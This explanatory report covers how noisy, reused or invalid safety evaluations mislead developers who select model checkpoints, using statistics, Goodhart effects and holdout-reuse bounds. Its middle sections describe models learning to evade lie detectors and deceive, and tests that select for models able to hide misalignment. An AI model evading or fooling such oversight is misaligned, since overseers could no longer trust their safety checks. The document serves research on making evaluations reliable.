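# Reliability of safety evaluations used to select successive model checkpoints

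## How safety scores decide which checkpoint comes next

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training changes in many small steps. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each is a complete working model that they can test, release, or train further. Checkpoints behave differently, so developers have to choose among them. They base the choice partly on safety evaluations, tests whose results they treat as evidence of how safely a model behaves. These results are sometimes wrong. How much the errors matter depends on their size, how often developers rely on the same test, and what happens to a model after it passes.

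### Many checkpoints, three kinds of decision

One training run can produce many checkpoints. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes saving one every 25 steps and choosing among eight. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its saved versions "snapshots". In its 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it says it generally evaluates several snapshots for dangerous capabilities, then bases its decision on the release candidates and the trends it saw during training.

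Developers have to choose between checkpoints because later ones aren't always better. In *SafeBranch* (2026), a paper on safety training for agents in a simulated world, one training method's safety score fell at step 70 before reaching its best at step 90. The paper's full method peaked at step 30, and by step 150 its agent completed only 31% of its tasks. The evaluation had only 32 tasks and each method had one training run, so some of the smaller changes are probably noise.

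Developers use a safety score, the number an evaluation reports for a model, in three ways. The simplest is to pick the best of several checkpoints. *SafeBranch*, for example, takes the checkpoint with the highest safety score for each method. Developers can also use a score to pass or fail a single checkpoint, under a rule called a gate. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a detailed set of gates, though for task performance and not for safety. Among other requirements, a checkpoint must beat the base model by more than the noise on at least 500 held-out questions, which are questions not used to train or choose it. The same script must score both models, and the developers must fix the thresholds before the run. Finally, after a bad score, developers may discard the latest stretch of training and return to an earlier checkpoint.

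Actual procedures combine these methods. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes training meant to suppress certain tasks in models that control robots while leaving other tasks intact. A checkpoint qualifies if the robot succeeds on at most 10% of the suppressed tasks and its success rate on the others has fallen by at most ten percentage points. The researchers then choose the qualifying checkpoint with the highest success rate on the retained tasks, taking the earlier one if there is a tie. They run the held-out evaluation only after making this choice.

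*SafeBranch* used the same 32 tasks to choose its checkpoints and to report part of its results. The self-report study treats this as training on the test set. To check whether its own results were affected, it split 100 prompts into random halves 200 times, each time choosing the best checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. The two scores matched in every setting, so choosing among eight checkpoints did not visibly inflate the score. This is reassuring for a short list of candidates and a single round of selection.

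### One candidate, once round the loop

Suppose a company tests its chat assistant on a fixed evaluation set of 400 prompts that ask for harmful help. The version now in use, the incumbent, gives harmful help on 20 of the prompts, a failure rate of 5%. The company trains the incumbent further on new data to produce a possible replacement, the candidate. The candidate fails on 16 of the same 400 prompts, or 4%.

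The company's gate accepts any candidate with a lower failure rate than the incumbent, so this candidate becomes the new incumbent. The next round of training starts from its weights, and the next candidate will inherit most of its behaviour, including any faults that the 400 prompts missed. If this candidate had failed 24 times, the company would have gone back to the old weights and tried different data or settings. A developer may repeat this cycle of training, evaluation, and acceptance or rejection a handful of times or hundreds of times.

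The safety score estimates true safety, which is how safely the model would behave with all the users and requests in its intended use. Nobody in the selection loop observes true safety, and four things can make the score differ from it.

One source of error in safety scores is sampling error, which depends on which prompts ended up in the set and which answers the model happened to give. Another is adaptive reuse, which means using an evaluation set again after its earlier results have influenced the candidates. Scores can then rise without the model becoming safer, just as a student who resits the same exam after seeing the marked answers can do better without knowing the subject any better. Later sections cover what can be proved about adaptive reuse. Scores can also have low validity, meaning that they don't closely track true safety across candidates. Even a precise test that is protected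 from reuse can measure the wrong thing. Finally, a model may behave differently when it is tested.

Using more prompts reduces the first of these, sampling error, but does little for the other three. For example, a million prompts of the wrong kind would very precisely measure the wrong thing. Sampling error is still worth examining first because it has a formula and is often large enough by itself to make the scores unreliable.

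### How far off one score can be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts by supposing that the prompts in an evaluation set are a random draw from a much larger population of prompts that nobody has written down. Developers want the failure rate over that population. What they have is the rate on the draw. If each prompt ends in a pass or a failure and the prompts are independent, the typical size of the error, called the standard error, is

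$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the observed failure rate and $n$ the number of prompts. For the incumbent, with 5% failures on 400 prompts, this gives $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 400} \approx 0.011$, or 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval, about ±2.1 points, so the population rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.9% to 7.1%. The candidate's 4% sits comfortably inside that range, and it has an error of its own. If the company had tested the two models on separate sets of 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

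$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

which is bigger than the 1-point gap it is supposed to judge. On this evidence nobody can tell the two models apart.

Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. Near 50% accuracy, the 95% interval is ±16.3 points on 36 questions and ±4.4 points on 500. Verma had been choosing checkpoints of a search agent, again by task accuracy, on sets of about 36 questions. When he re-ran them on 500, the rankings of neighbouring checkpoints flipped.

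The formula itself is also unreliable for small sets. It assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which the central limit theorem guarantees only for many independent results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the proportion was lower for smaller sets. The problem most relevant to safety occurs when a model fails on none of its prompts. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty about the true failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend, among other options, the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that avoids this problem. For zero failures on 100 prompts, it runs from 0% to about 3.7%. For the incumbent's 20 failures on 400, it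 runs from 3.3% to 7.6%, close to the simple formula's interval but shifted upwards, so the choice of formula hardly matters at that size.

### Giving both models the same prompts

The company did better than the separate-sets calculation suggests, because it tested both models on the same 400 prompts. Some prompts are hard for any model and some are easy. When two models take different sets, one of them may look worse only because it drew more of the hard prompts. On a shared set that piece of luck hits both and cancels when one subtracts the scores. Miller's formula for this paired comparison makes the saving explicit:

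$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across prompts between the two models' results. The last term subtracts more when the same prompts are hard for both models.

Suppose both models fail on 14 of the 400 prompts, the incumbent alone fails on 6 more, and the candidate alone fails on 2 more. The models get the same result on 392 prompts, so all the evidence about which is safer comes from the other 8. The correlation between their results is about 0.77, which cuts the standard error of the difference from 1.5 points to 0.7 without any extra prompts. That still isn't enough to tell which model is safer, because the candidate looks 1 point better, give or take 1.4.

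A correlation of 0.77 may also be too high. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually about as large as the error of a single model's score, which here would be 1.1 points. Wang expects pairing to reduce the error more when the models are closely related, as successive checkpoints are. However, all of his data come from tests of whether answers are correct, and he leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of evaluation.

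Wang also divides sampling error into error from the choice of prompts and error from the model's own variability, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try. Developers can average out the second kind by running each prompt repeatedly. In one example, he compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on 500 coding tasks. He found no meaningful difference when he treated the scores as unpaired. Pairing them gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, short of the customary 1.96, and averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging across checkpoints helps when comparing two training methods but is less useful for choosing one of the five checkpoints.

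The same distinction applies to the chart that developers look at most, the safety score plotted against training steps. A smooth climb over twenty checkpoints is weaker evidence than it looks, because every point comes from the same prompts. The smoothness reflects only the model's variability and doesn't show how the curve would look with a different sample of prompts.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts the company would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point improvement, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about 1,560 shared prompts if the two models kept agreeing as closely as they do above. With separate sets, it would need about 6,700 prompts for each model. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied this kind of calculation to two accuracy leaderboards based on large public benchmarks and found that many adjacent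 models were too close together for the benchmark to distinguish.

### When 400 prompts are worth fewer than 400

All of this assumes that the prompts are independent, but evaluation sets often contain groups of related prompts, such as ten wordings of one request or one scenario with the names changed. A model that fails on the first wording will probably fail on the second, so the second adds little information. In the extreme case, where a model fails on all ten wordings of a request or none, 400 prompts built from 40 requests give only as much information as 40 independent prompts, and the uncertainty grows from ±2.1 points to roughly ±6.8.

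Real sets fall in between. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. It was nearly twice the naive one on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, but only a tenth larger on a second reading test. The remedy is to treat each family of related questions as a single unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which puts paraphrases of each question to a model, estimates its error by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that even this correction falls short when there are few families.

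Grading adds error that testing more prompts does not reveal. Many evaluations use a second language model as the judge, and changing the judge or the wording of its instructions can change the verdicts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in safety and ideology applications the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that account for this variation. Adding prompts widens the gap, because it shrinks the stated error but not the error from the judge. Verma found a similar discrepancy without a judge model. Two evaluations of the same agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. He lists possible causes, including the data split and the code that extracts answers, but does not resolve the conflict.

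### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

Whatever the error, a gate has to return a yes or a no, so it can go wrong in two ways.

| | The candidate is safe and no worse than the incumbent | The candidate is unsafe, or worse than the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| The gate accepts | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| The gate rejects | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The company's candidate scored 1 point better, give or take 1.4, so whether it passes depends on the gate's rule. It fails if the gate requires clear evidence of improvement, but passes if the gate rejects only on clear evidence of harm. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and only a better evaluation reduces both.

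A false acceptance is worse than a false rejection because the faulty model becomes the incumbent. The next round of training starts from its weights, and the next candidate only has to look better than it. A false rejection wastes some training, but the company keeps an incumbent that is exactly as safe as before.

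## What one evaluation's errors do to the model that passes

The number of unsafe models that pass an evaluation depends on both the test's accuracy and the share of candidates that are unsafe. If nearly every candidate is safe, most of the models that pass will be safe even if the test is poor. If few candidates are safe, a test that catches most of the unsafe ones can still pass as many unsafe models as safe ones.

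### The chance that a passing model is safe

Suppose that 10% of the candidates a company trains are safe and the rest are unsafe. Safe candidates pass its safety evaluation 95% of the time, and unsafe ones pass 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are safe, and 95 of those pass. The other 900 are unsafe, and 90 of those pass. So 185 candidates pass, and 95 of them, or 51%, are safe.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

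$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.10} \approx 0.51$$

Here $s$ is the base rate, the share of all candidates that are safe, $a$ is the chance that a safe candidate passes, and $b$ is the chance that an unsafe one does. The test passes at least 90% of safe candidates and only 10% of unsafe ones, yet 49% of the candidates that pass are unsafe.

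The answer changes a great deal with the base rate and with $b$. This table keeps $a$ at 95% and gives the chance that a passing model is safe:

| Share of candidates that are safe | Unsafe ones pass 1% of the time | Unsafe ones pass 10% of the time | Unsafe ones pass 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 91% | 51% | 17% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 66% |

Even if the test passed every safe candidate, the probability that a passing model is safe would rise only from 51% to 53%. If 10% of candidates are safe, the company would need a test that passes no more than about 0.56% of unsafe candidates to be 95% sure that a passing model is safe. To be 95% confident that a test meets that limit, the company would have to run it on about 540 independent unsafe models and see every one fail.

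Developers rarely know these error rates. *Calibrating alignment evals* notes that a 97% pass rate means something very different on a test with 60% sensitivity (the share of real problems it catches) than on one with 99%. It suggests measuring sensitivity with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. That would help estimate $b$ if the deliberate misbehaviour resembles the accidental kind. It would not reveal the base rate, which nobody can observe directly.

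### Discarding failures and trying again

A company whose candidate fails will usually train another one. Retrying doesn't by itself make a pass less reliable if each new candidate comes independently from the same distribution. Each attempt then has a 9.5% chance of producing a safe model that passes and a 9% chance of producing an unsafe one that passes, so the company will need 5.4 attempts on average. The model that finally passes is safe with probability 51%, however many attempts it took.

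But the distribution can change after a failure, because developers adjust the training, and some adjustments remove the symptom that the test detected without removing its cause. If unsafe candidates start to pass half the time, a passing model has a 17% chance of being safe.

This would look like progress to the company, because the share of candidates that pass would rise from 18.5% to 54.5%. The same rise would occur if the test stayed as good as before and the share of safe candidates grew to 52%, but then a passing model would be safe with probability 91%. The company can't tell from the pass rate alone which of these has happened.

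Retrying can also mislead when the test stays the same. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls the assumption that attempts are independent very unrealistic. Successive training runs differ by a few settings, and the ideas behind them come from the same people. If one attempt fails because the whole approach is bad, the next will probably fail for the same reason.

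Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company's approach is good, in which case half its candidates are safe, and an 80% chance that it never produces a safe model. The average base rate is still 10%, and a first candidate that passes is still safe with probability 51%. But if four candidates fail and the fifth passes, the failures are strong evidence that the approach is bad, and the fifth is safe with probability only 8%. Overall, a company that retries until a candidate passes ends up with a safe model 18% of the time. A developer who reports the pass but not the number of failures before it therefore leaves out much of the evidence.

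### Testing with a detector or training against it

Developers can also use a safety test in training, by rewarding the model for passing it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, also on the Alignment Forum, argues that this is much worse than keeping the test for the end. In its example, 90% of developers' training ideas produce a misaligned model, meaning one with goals they did not intend. The test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The test is also easy to get around, because every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes.

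If developers train against this test, training will probably make that small change to the weights. Misaligned models then pass too, and the chance that a passing model is aligned drops back to 10%. If developers save the test for the end, discard each model that fails and start again with another idea, nothing pushes misaligned models towards passing, and the chance stays at 50%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the drop to 10% rests on a guess about what training would do, as the post acknowledges.

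*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on that guess. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help label the answers from which a language model learned. With GRPO, a training method in which the model generates its own answers and learns from how they are rated, training sometimes produced models that evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. However, GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught enough of the lies, or when training penalised the model strongly enough for moving away from its original behaviour. With DPO, which learns from answers collected beforehand, deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Training against a detector is therefore risky, but the post's claim that it is "doomed" is too strong.

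The post's case for validation also assumes that developers draw ideas at random from a list and want only a pass. Real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they often want the highest score. The post concedes both points but argues that validation is still much closer to random search than training is. It also accepts that validation can't make up for a very low starting share of aligned models. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

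*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* is a reply to this argument. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds of safe after passing} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})} \times \text{odds of safe before}$$

In the company's case the fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is 9.5 and the odds beforehand are 1 to 9. Multiplying them gives odds of about 1.06 to 1, or a 51% chance that a model that passes is safe. Training on the test may lower the likelihood ratio, but it may also produce more safe models. If unsafe models start to pass more often than safe ones, the ratio falls below 1, and selecting on the test makes the chosen model less likely to be safe. If every model passes, the ratio is 1 and the test makes no difference. Even then, the company would be more likely to select a safe model than before if training on the test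 raised the share of safe candidates from 10% to more than 51%.

The reply gives some reasons to think this could happen. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake its answers and its values may not yet have settled, so rewarding good answers might shape those values. A company also can't discard five training runs to get one pass when each run costs billions of dollars. But the reply also describes tests that would do harm if developers trained on them. For example, a test that rewards a model for confessing few mistakes could favour models that hide their mistakes over mostly aligned ones that admit to some.

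The disagreement is over whether training on a test raises the base rate enough to make up for the damage to the test. The reply doesn't measure this, and a company would struggle to, because the obvious test to use is the one that training has damaged, so it would need a held-out evaluation. The reply recommends using good tests on throwaway training runs to learn which methods work, and then training with the best of those methods.

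The behavioral selection model, a way of predicting what motivations an AI system will end up with, gives a reason to doubt that the base rate would rise much. It holds that a motivation gains influence when training selects the behaviour it produces. A model motivated to be safe and one motivated to pass tests will both pass, so selecting for passes favours them equally, and which one the company gets depends on which was more common to begin with. This assumes that the two behave identically when tested. A test that examines a model's internal workings, or puts it in a situation it doesn't recognise as a test, might still distinguish them.

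A second test therefore helps only if it catches unsafe models that the first one missed. In the company's case, a model that passes one test has a 51% chance of being safe. If a second test has the same error rates but independent errors, a model that passes both has a 91% chance of being safe. A third such test raises the chance to 99%.

### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way of developing AI systems that relies on many different tests. Developers fine-tune a base model (train it further) to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points they audit it with many methods in parallel, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour and tools for finding worrying patterns inside the network. If they see a warning sign, they look for its cause, go back as far in the fine-tuning as they need to, and try again with what they have learned. They repeat this until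 the warning signs stop, or change plans if the model keeps failing in the same way. They keep monitoring the model after release, and if they see a serious new warning sign, they again look for its cause.

The proposal rests on the hypothesis that the process will probably reach a model without warning signs after a fairly small number of rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic says it is not certain of this. It expects that no model with roughly human-expert abilities could evade detection by half a dozen good tests at once, but that the approach will start to fail for systems far better than humans at reasoning.

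The chance that an unsafe model passes every test depends heavily on how independent the tests' errors are. If each of six tests misses 10% of unsafe models and their errors are independent, only one unsafe model in a million passes them all. If they all miss the same models, one in ten does. Anthropic suggests checking this with a "red team" of researchers who know all the tests and try to build a misaligned model that passes them. Such a model would expose a weakness in the tests, but failure to build one would be only indirect evidence of safety, because many other misaligned models are possible.

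Repeatedly testing and changing a model is a form of adaptive reuse of the tests. It lies somewhere between the random retrying and the direct training in the Alignment Forum argument, because developers don't reward the model for passing but do use each failure to decide what to change. Anthropic warns that every round therefore selects, to some extent, for passing the tests. A model that passes after many rounds may have been accidentally selected for its ability to evade them.

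Finding the cause of a warning sign is meant to make the model safer and not just better at passing tests. In Anthropic's example, if repeated rounds raised the pass rate of unsafe candidates from 10% to 50%, the share of safe candidates would have to grow from 10% to 36% for a passing model to keep a 51% chance of being safe. Anthropic has not measured how many rounds the tests can withstand, but it thinks developers with excellent versions of all its proposed tests could plausibly run the process thousands of times without much damage to the tests, while developers with two or three tests and bad luck could fail after a handful of rounds. It adds that the more rounds developers need, the more useful it is to introduce new tests late in the process.

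### Picking the highest of N scores

Developers often compare several checkpoints and keep the one with the best score. Here it helps to treat safety as a matter of degree. Measure both the safety score and true safety in standard deviations from the average candidate, with higher numbers meaning safer. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, a candidate with score $z$ has an expected true safety of $\rho z$. This holds for the winner too, so for $N$ independent candidates

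$$\text{expected gain in true safety} = \rho \, E_N$$

where $E_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal values. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula for such values, which for the maximum becomes

$$E_N = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \phi(x)\, dx$$

where $\phi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The result is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100.

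With a correlation of 0.5, picking the best of 10 candidates gives an expected gain of 0.77 standard deviations. Picking the best of 100 gives 1.25, so testing ten times as many candidates adds less than half a standard deviation. Raising the correlation to 0.8 with only 10 candidates would give about the same gain as picking the best of 100 at 0.5. Checkpoints from one training run usually offer less choice than the same number of independent candidates, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model.

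The winner's score overstates its safety. The best of 10 candidates scores 1.54 standard deviations above average, but its true safety is only 0.77 standard deviations above average. A candidate can score highest because it is safer or because its error happened to be favourable, and usually both contribute. The winner has about a one in five chance of being less safe than the average candidate.

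The gap can be even larger in percentage points. Suppose ten candidates have an average failure rate of 5% and their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. If each score is the true rate plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.5 between scores and true rates means the true rates have a standard deviation of only half a point. The candidate with the lowest score will then score about 3.5% on average, but its true failure rate will average about 4.6%.

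Retesting the selected checkpoint on fresh prompts removes the part of this gap that comes from sampling error. The self-report study's split-half check found no gap, which suggests that sampling error was small compared with the real differences between its checkpoints. But both halves came from the same set of prompts, so the check could not detect low validity.

### When the highest scores are mostly error

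This shrinking of the winner's advantage is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With normally distributed errors, the effect is fairly mild. The winner is less safe than it looks, but adding candidates still improves the winner's expected safety.

Other kinds of error can remove the benefit altogether. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as true value $V$ plus an independent error $X$, and ask what happens to $V$ when only candidates above a very high threshold $t$ qualify. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of $V$, then

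$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid V + X \ge t] = E[V]$$

In the limit, selection does not raise the expected value of $V$. But if the error has a sufficiently light tail and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected value of $V$ grows without bound.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that became part of this paper, explains why the tails matter. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the numbers at least four standard deviations above average are at least five above. Because more extreme numbers are so much rarer, a very high total of value and error usually comes from both being moderately high. With heavy tails, one extreme number is more likely than two fairly large ones. If errors have the heavier tail, that extreme number is almost always an error.

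A safety score expressed as a percentage can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but rare, large errors can have a similar effect. Suppose a grading bug gives one candidate in 100, on average, a near-perfect score regardless of its true safety. With 10 candidates, the chance that at least one benefits is 10%, and the bug lowers the expected gain at a correlation of 0.5 from 0.77 to 0.70. With 100 candidates, the chance is 63% and the gain falls from 1.25 to 0.46, so the company would do better to test 10 candidates than 100. The gain peaks at a little over 20 candidates and then falls towards zero.

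"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. When a commenter on the blog post objected that ending up where one started is hardly a catastrophe, the post's writers replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model completely loses one skill while learning another. They also pointed out that selection can't make things worse than average if the error is independent of the true value, as their model assumes. The result could still be dangerous for a developer, because a model no safer than a random candidate would have an excellent score.

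The weakest assumption in this work is that errors are independent of true value. Without it, selection can fail even when errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value has a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have no error. Scores are more accurate for the best candidates than they would be if all candidates had the same error distribution, but the highest scores go to middling candidates with large positive errors. The benefit of selection therefore approaches zero as selection gets stronger.

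Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse a related case. They study reward models, which score a language model's answers, and ask when picking the highest-scoring answer will pick a wrong one. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a small number of answers favours the correct ones and a large number favours the wrong ones. With normal scores, the change happens at roughly

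$$n^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ are their standard deviations. The same mathematics would apply to safe and unsafe checkpoints. If safe ones scored 1 point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for safe and 1.5 for unsafe, the change would come at around 7 candidates. With a gap of 2 points, it would come at around 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide for small numbers, but unsafe checkpoints could well vary more than safe ones if some fail openly and others have learned to pass.

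How often this happens in practice is less clear. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two reward models mostly looked light-tailed. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) simulated picking the highest-scoring of up to 512 answers. With normally distributed errors, the chosen answer's true value kept rising as the number of answers grew, but with clearly heavy-tailed errors it rose and then fell. A stronger correlation between score and true value delayed and softened the fall but did not prevent it. When errors were largest for the worst answers, even normally distributed errors could make the chosen answer worse than a random one.

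In real data with 32 answers per question, the top-scoring eighth of answers was less often correct than average in only six of 65 combinations of task and reward model, and all six involved the same programming test. These results are about correctness, so they don't show how often safety scores mislead in this way. To run the same check on checkpoints, developers would need an independent measure of how safe the top-scoring ones are.

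## Proven bounds on scores from a reused evaluation set

Testing many candidates on one evaluation set raises the chance that at least one score is badly wrong. If the developer chose the candidates in advance, guaranteeing accurate scores for a hundred checkpoints takes little more than twice as many prompts as guaranteeing an accurate score for one. This guarantee fails once earlier scores influence what the developer trains next, as they do in any selection loop. Some methods restore it, but they need more prompts or hide most of the results from the developer.

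### Candidates chosen before anyone sees a score

Take a model with failure rate $R$ over some population of prompts, and let $\hat{R}$ be its failure rate on $n$ prompts drawn independently from that population. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$P(|\hat{R} - R| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

It holds for any number of prompts and any failure rate, without assuming a bell curve. For $k$ models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the $k$ separate chances. This is the union bound, and it holds however closely the models are related. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on scoring machine learning competitions, combine the two to get a total chance of at most $2ke^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. To keep that below $\delta$, a developer needs

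$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For scores within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence ($\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\delta = 0.05$), this comes to about 4,600 prompts for one checkpoint, 10,400 for a hundred and 16,100 for ten thousand. The number grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of $k$.

The bound is loose because it is so general. For a single model on the company's 400 prompts, it gives ±6.8 points, compared with ±2.1 from the standard error formula. Much of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality must also hold for models that fail half the time.

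When a model fails on none of its prompts, a simpler calculation gives a tighter limit. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A model with no failures on 400 prompts could still fail on 0.75% of requests. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 47,000 trials if the model fails once. To establish that bound for a hundred checkpoints at once, a developer would need about 76,000 clean trials of each.

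The bounds in this section concern how far a score can be from its expected value over the population the prompts came from. They don't show that the score is a valid measure of safety.

### When earlier scores shape the next candidate

Suppose an evaluation set contains 400 requests, half of them harmful. A model is correct when it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. Suppose also that a company trains 300 candidates, each of which decides whether to refuse using one irrelevant feature, such as whether the request has an even number of words. If the features behave like independent coin flips, every candidate has a true accuracy of 50%. Their scores vary around 50% by chance, and the scores above 50% average about 52%.

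The company now builds candidate 301, which takes the 150 or so features that scored above 50% and refuses whenever most of them point to refusal. Each of these features did slightly better than chance on these 400 requests by luck, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. Candidate 301 scores about 69% on the evaluation set but would get only 50% of new requests right.

If all 301 models had been chosen in advance, the union bound would put every score within 11 points of the truth with 95% probability. Candidate 301's score is off by 19 points. The bound holds for the first 300 models but doesn't cover candidate 301, because the company chose that model's features by looking at these 400 requests, and a different 400 would have led to a different model. A union bound over all $2^{300}$ sets of features the company could have chosen would be valid, but its margin would be ±51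 points.

Blum and Hardt call this kind of procedure a boosting attack. They prove that it can make a score's error grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas the error for candidates fixed in advance grows only like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$.

Reusing a holdout set can inflate scores even when nobody is cheating. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation of an analyst who built a classifier by a common method. She had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 features, none of them related to the answer. She kept the 500 features that correlated best with the answer on the training set, provided that the correlation also appeared in the holdout set, and combined them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation,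 which rotates the data between training and testing, would not have solved the problem.

### Fresh prompts or less feedback

The simplest remedy is to use a new evaluation set for every round. The company then tests each candidate on prompts that did not influence it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. For a hundred rounds at the accuracy above, the company would need 10,400 new prompts per round, or about a million in total. The new prompts would also have to come from the same population as before, which is hard to ensure if people write them by hand.

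Alternatively, the developer can keep one set and reveal less about the results. Suppose the developer learns only whether the gate accepted each candidate. The developer's plan then forms a tree that starts with the first candidate and branches to a different next candidate after each acceptance or rejection. The tree is fixed before anyone draws the prompts, provided that nothing else the developer uses depends on them. A hundred rounds give fewer than $2^{100}$ possible candidates, and a union bound over all of them requires about 91,000 prompts.

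Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the number further by limiting how many times a candidate may improve on the best so far. If the developer submits at most $T$ candidates, the number of possible histories leading to the $j$-th improvement is

$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

where the first model counts as the first improvement. With 50 candidates, at most seven improvements and 5,000 test examples, the margin is ±2.4 points for the first model and ±4.7 for the seventh.

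The cost of 2-point accuracy for a hundred candidates therefore depends heavily on how the developer uses the results:

| How the developer tests 100 candidates | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Chooses them all in advance and tests them on one set | 10,400 |
| Reuses one set, learns only whether each candidate is the best so far, and stops after seven improvements | 33,000 |
| Reuses one set and learns only whether the gate accepts each candidate | 91,000 |
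| Uses a fresh set for each candidate | 1,040,000 in total |

The 33,000-prompt guarantee covers only the candidates that became the best so far, which are the ones a developer would keep.

Even 33,000 prompts is a lot for a safety evaluation. With 400 prompts, 50 candidates and seven improvements, the margin would be ±17 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues also use an inequality that gives a tighter bound when failure rates are low. If the final model failed on 5% of the 400 prompts, this bound would still allow a true failure rate as high as about 16%.

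These counts also assume that the developer sees nothing else. A developer who reads the failed responses learns much more than whether the model passed. Anthropic's bumpers proposal calls for developers to find the cause of each warning sign, which requires detail that these methods withhold.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, does report scores, but only when they improve on the best reported score by more than a set step. Suppose the best reported failure rate is 5% and the step is 1 point. If the next candidate fails on 4.4% of prompts, the developer sees 5% again. If it fails on 3.8%, the Ladder rounds to the nearest step and reports 4%. The developer never sees small lucky differences, so they can't accumulate as they did in candidate 301.

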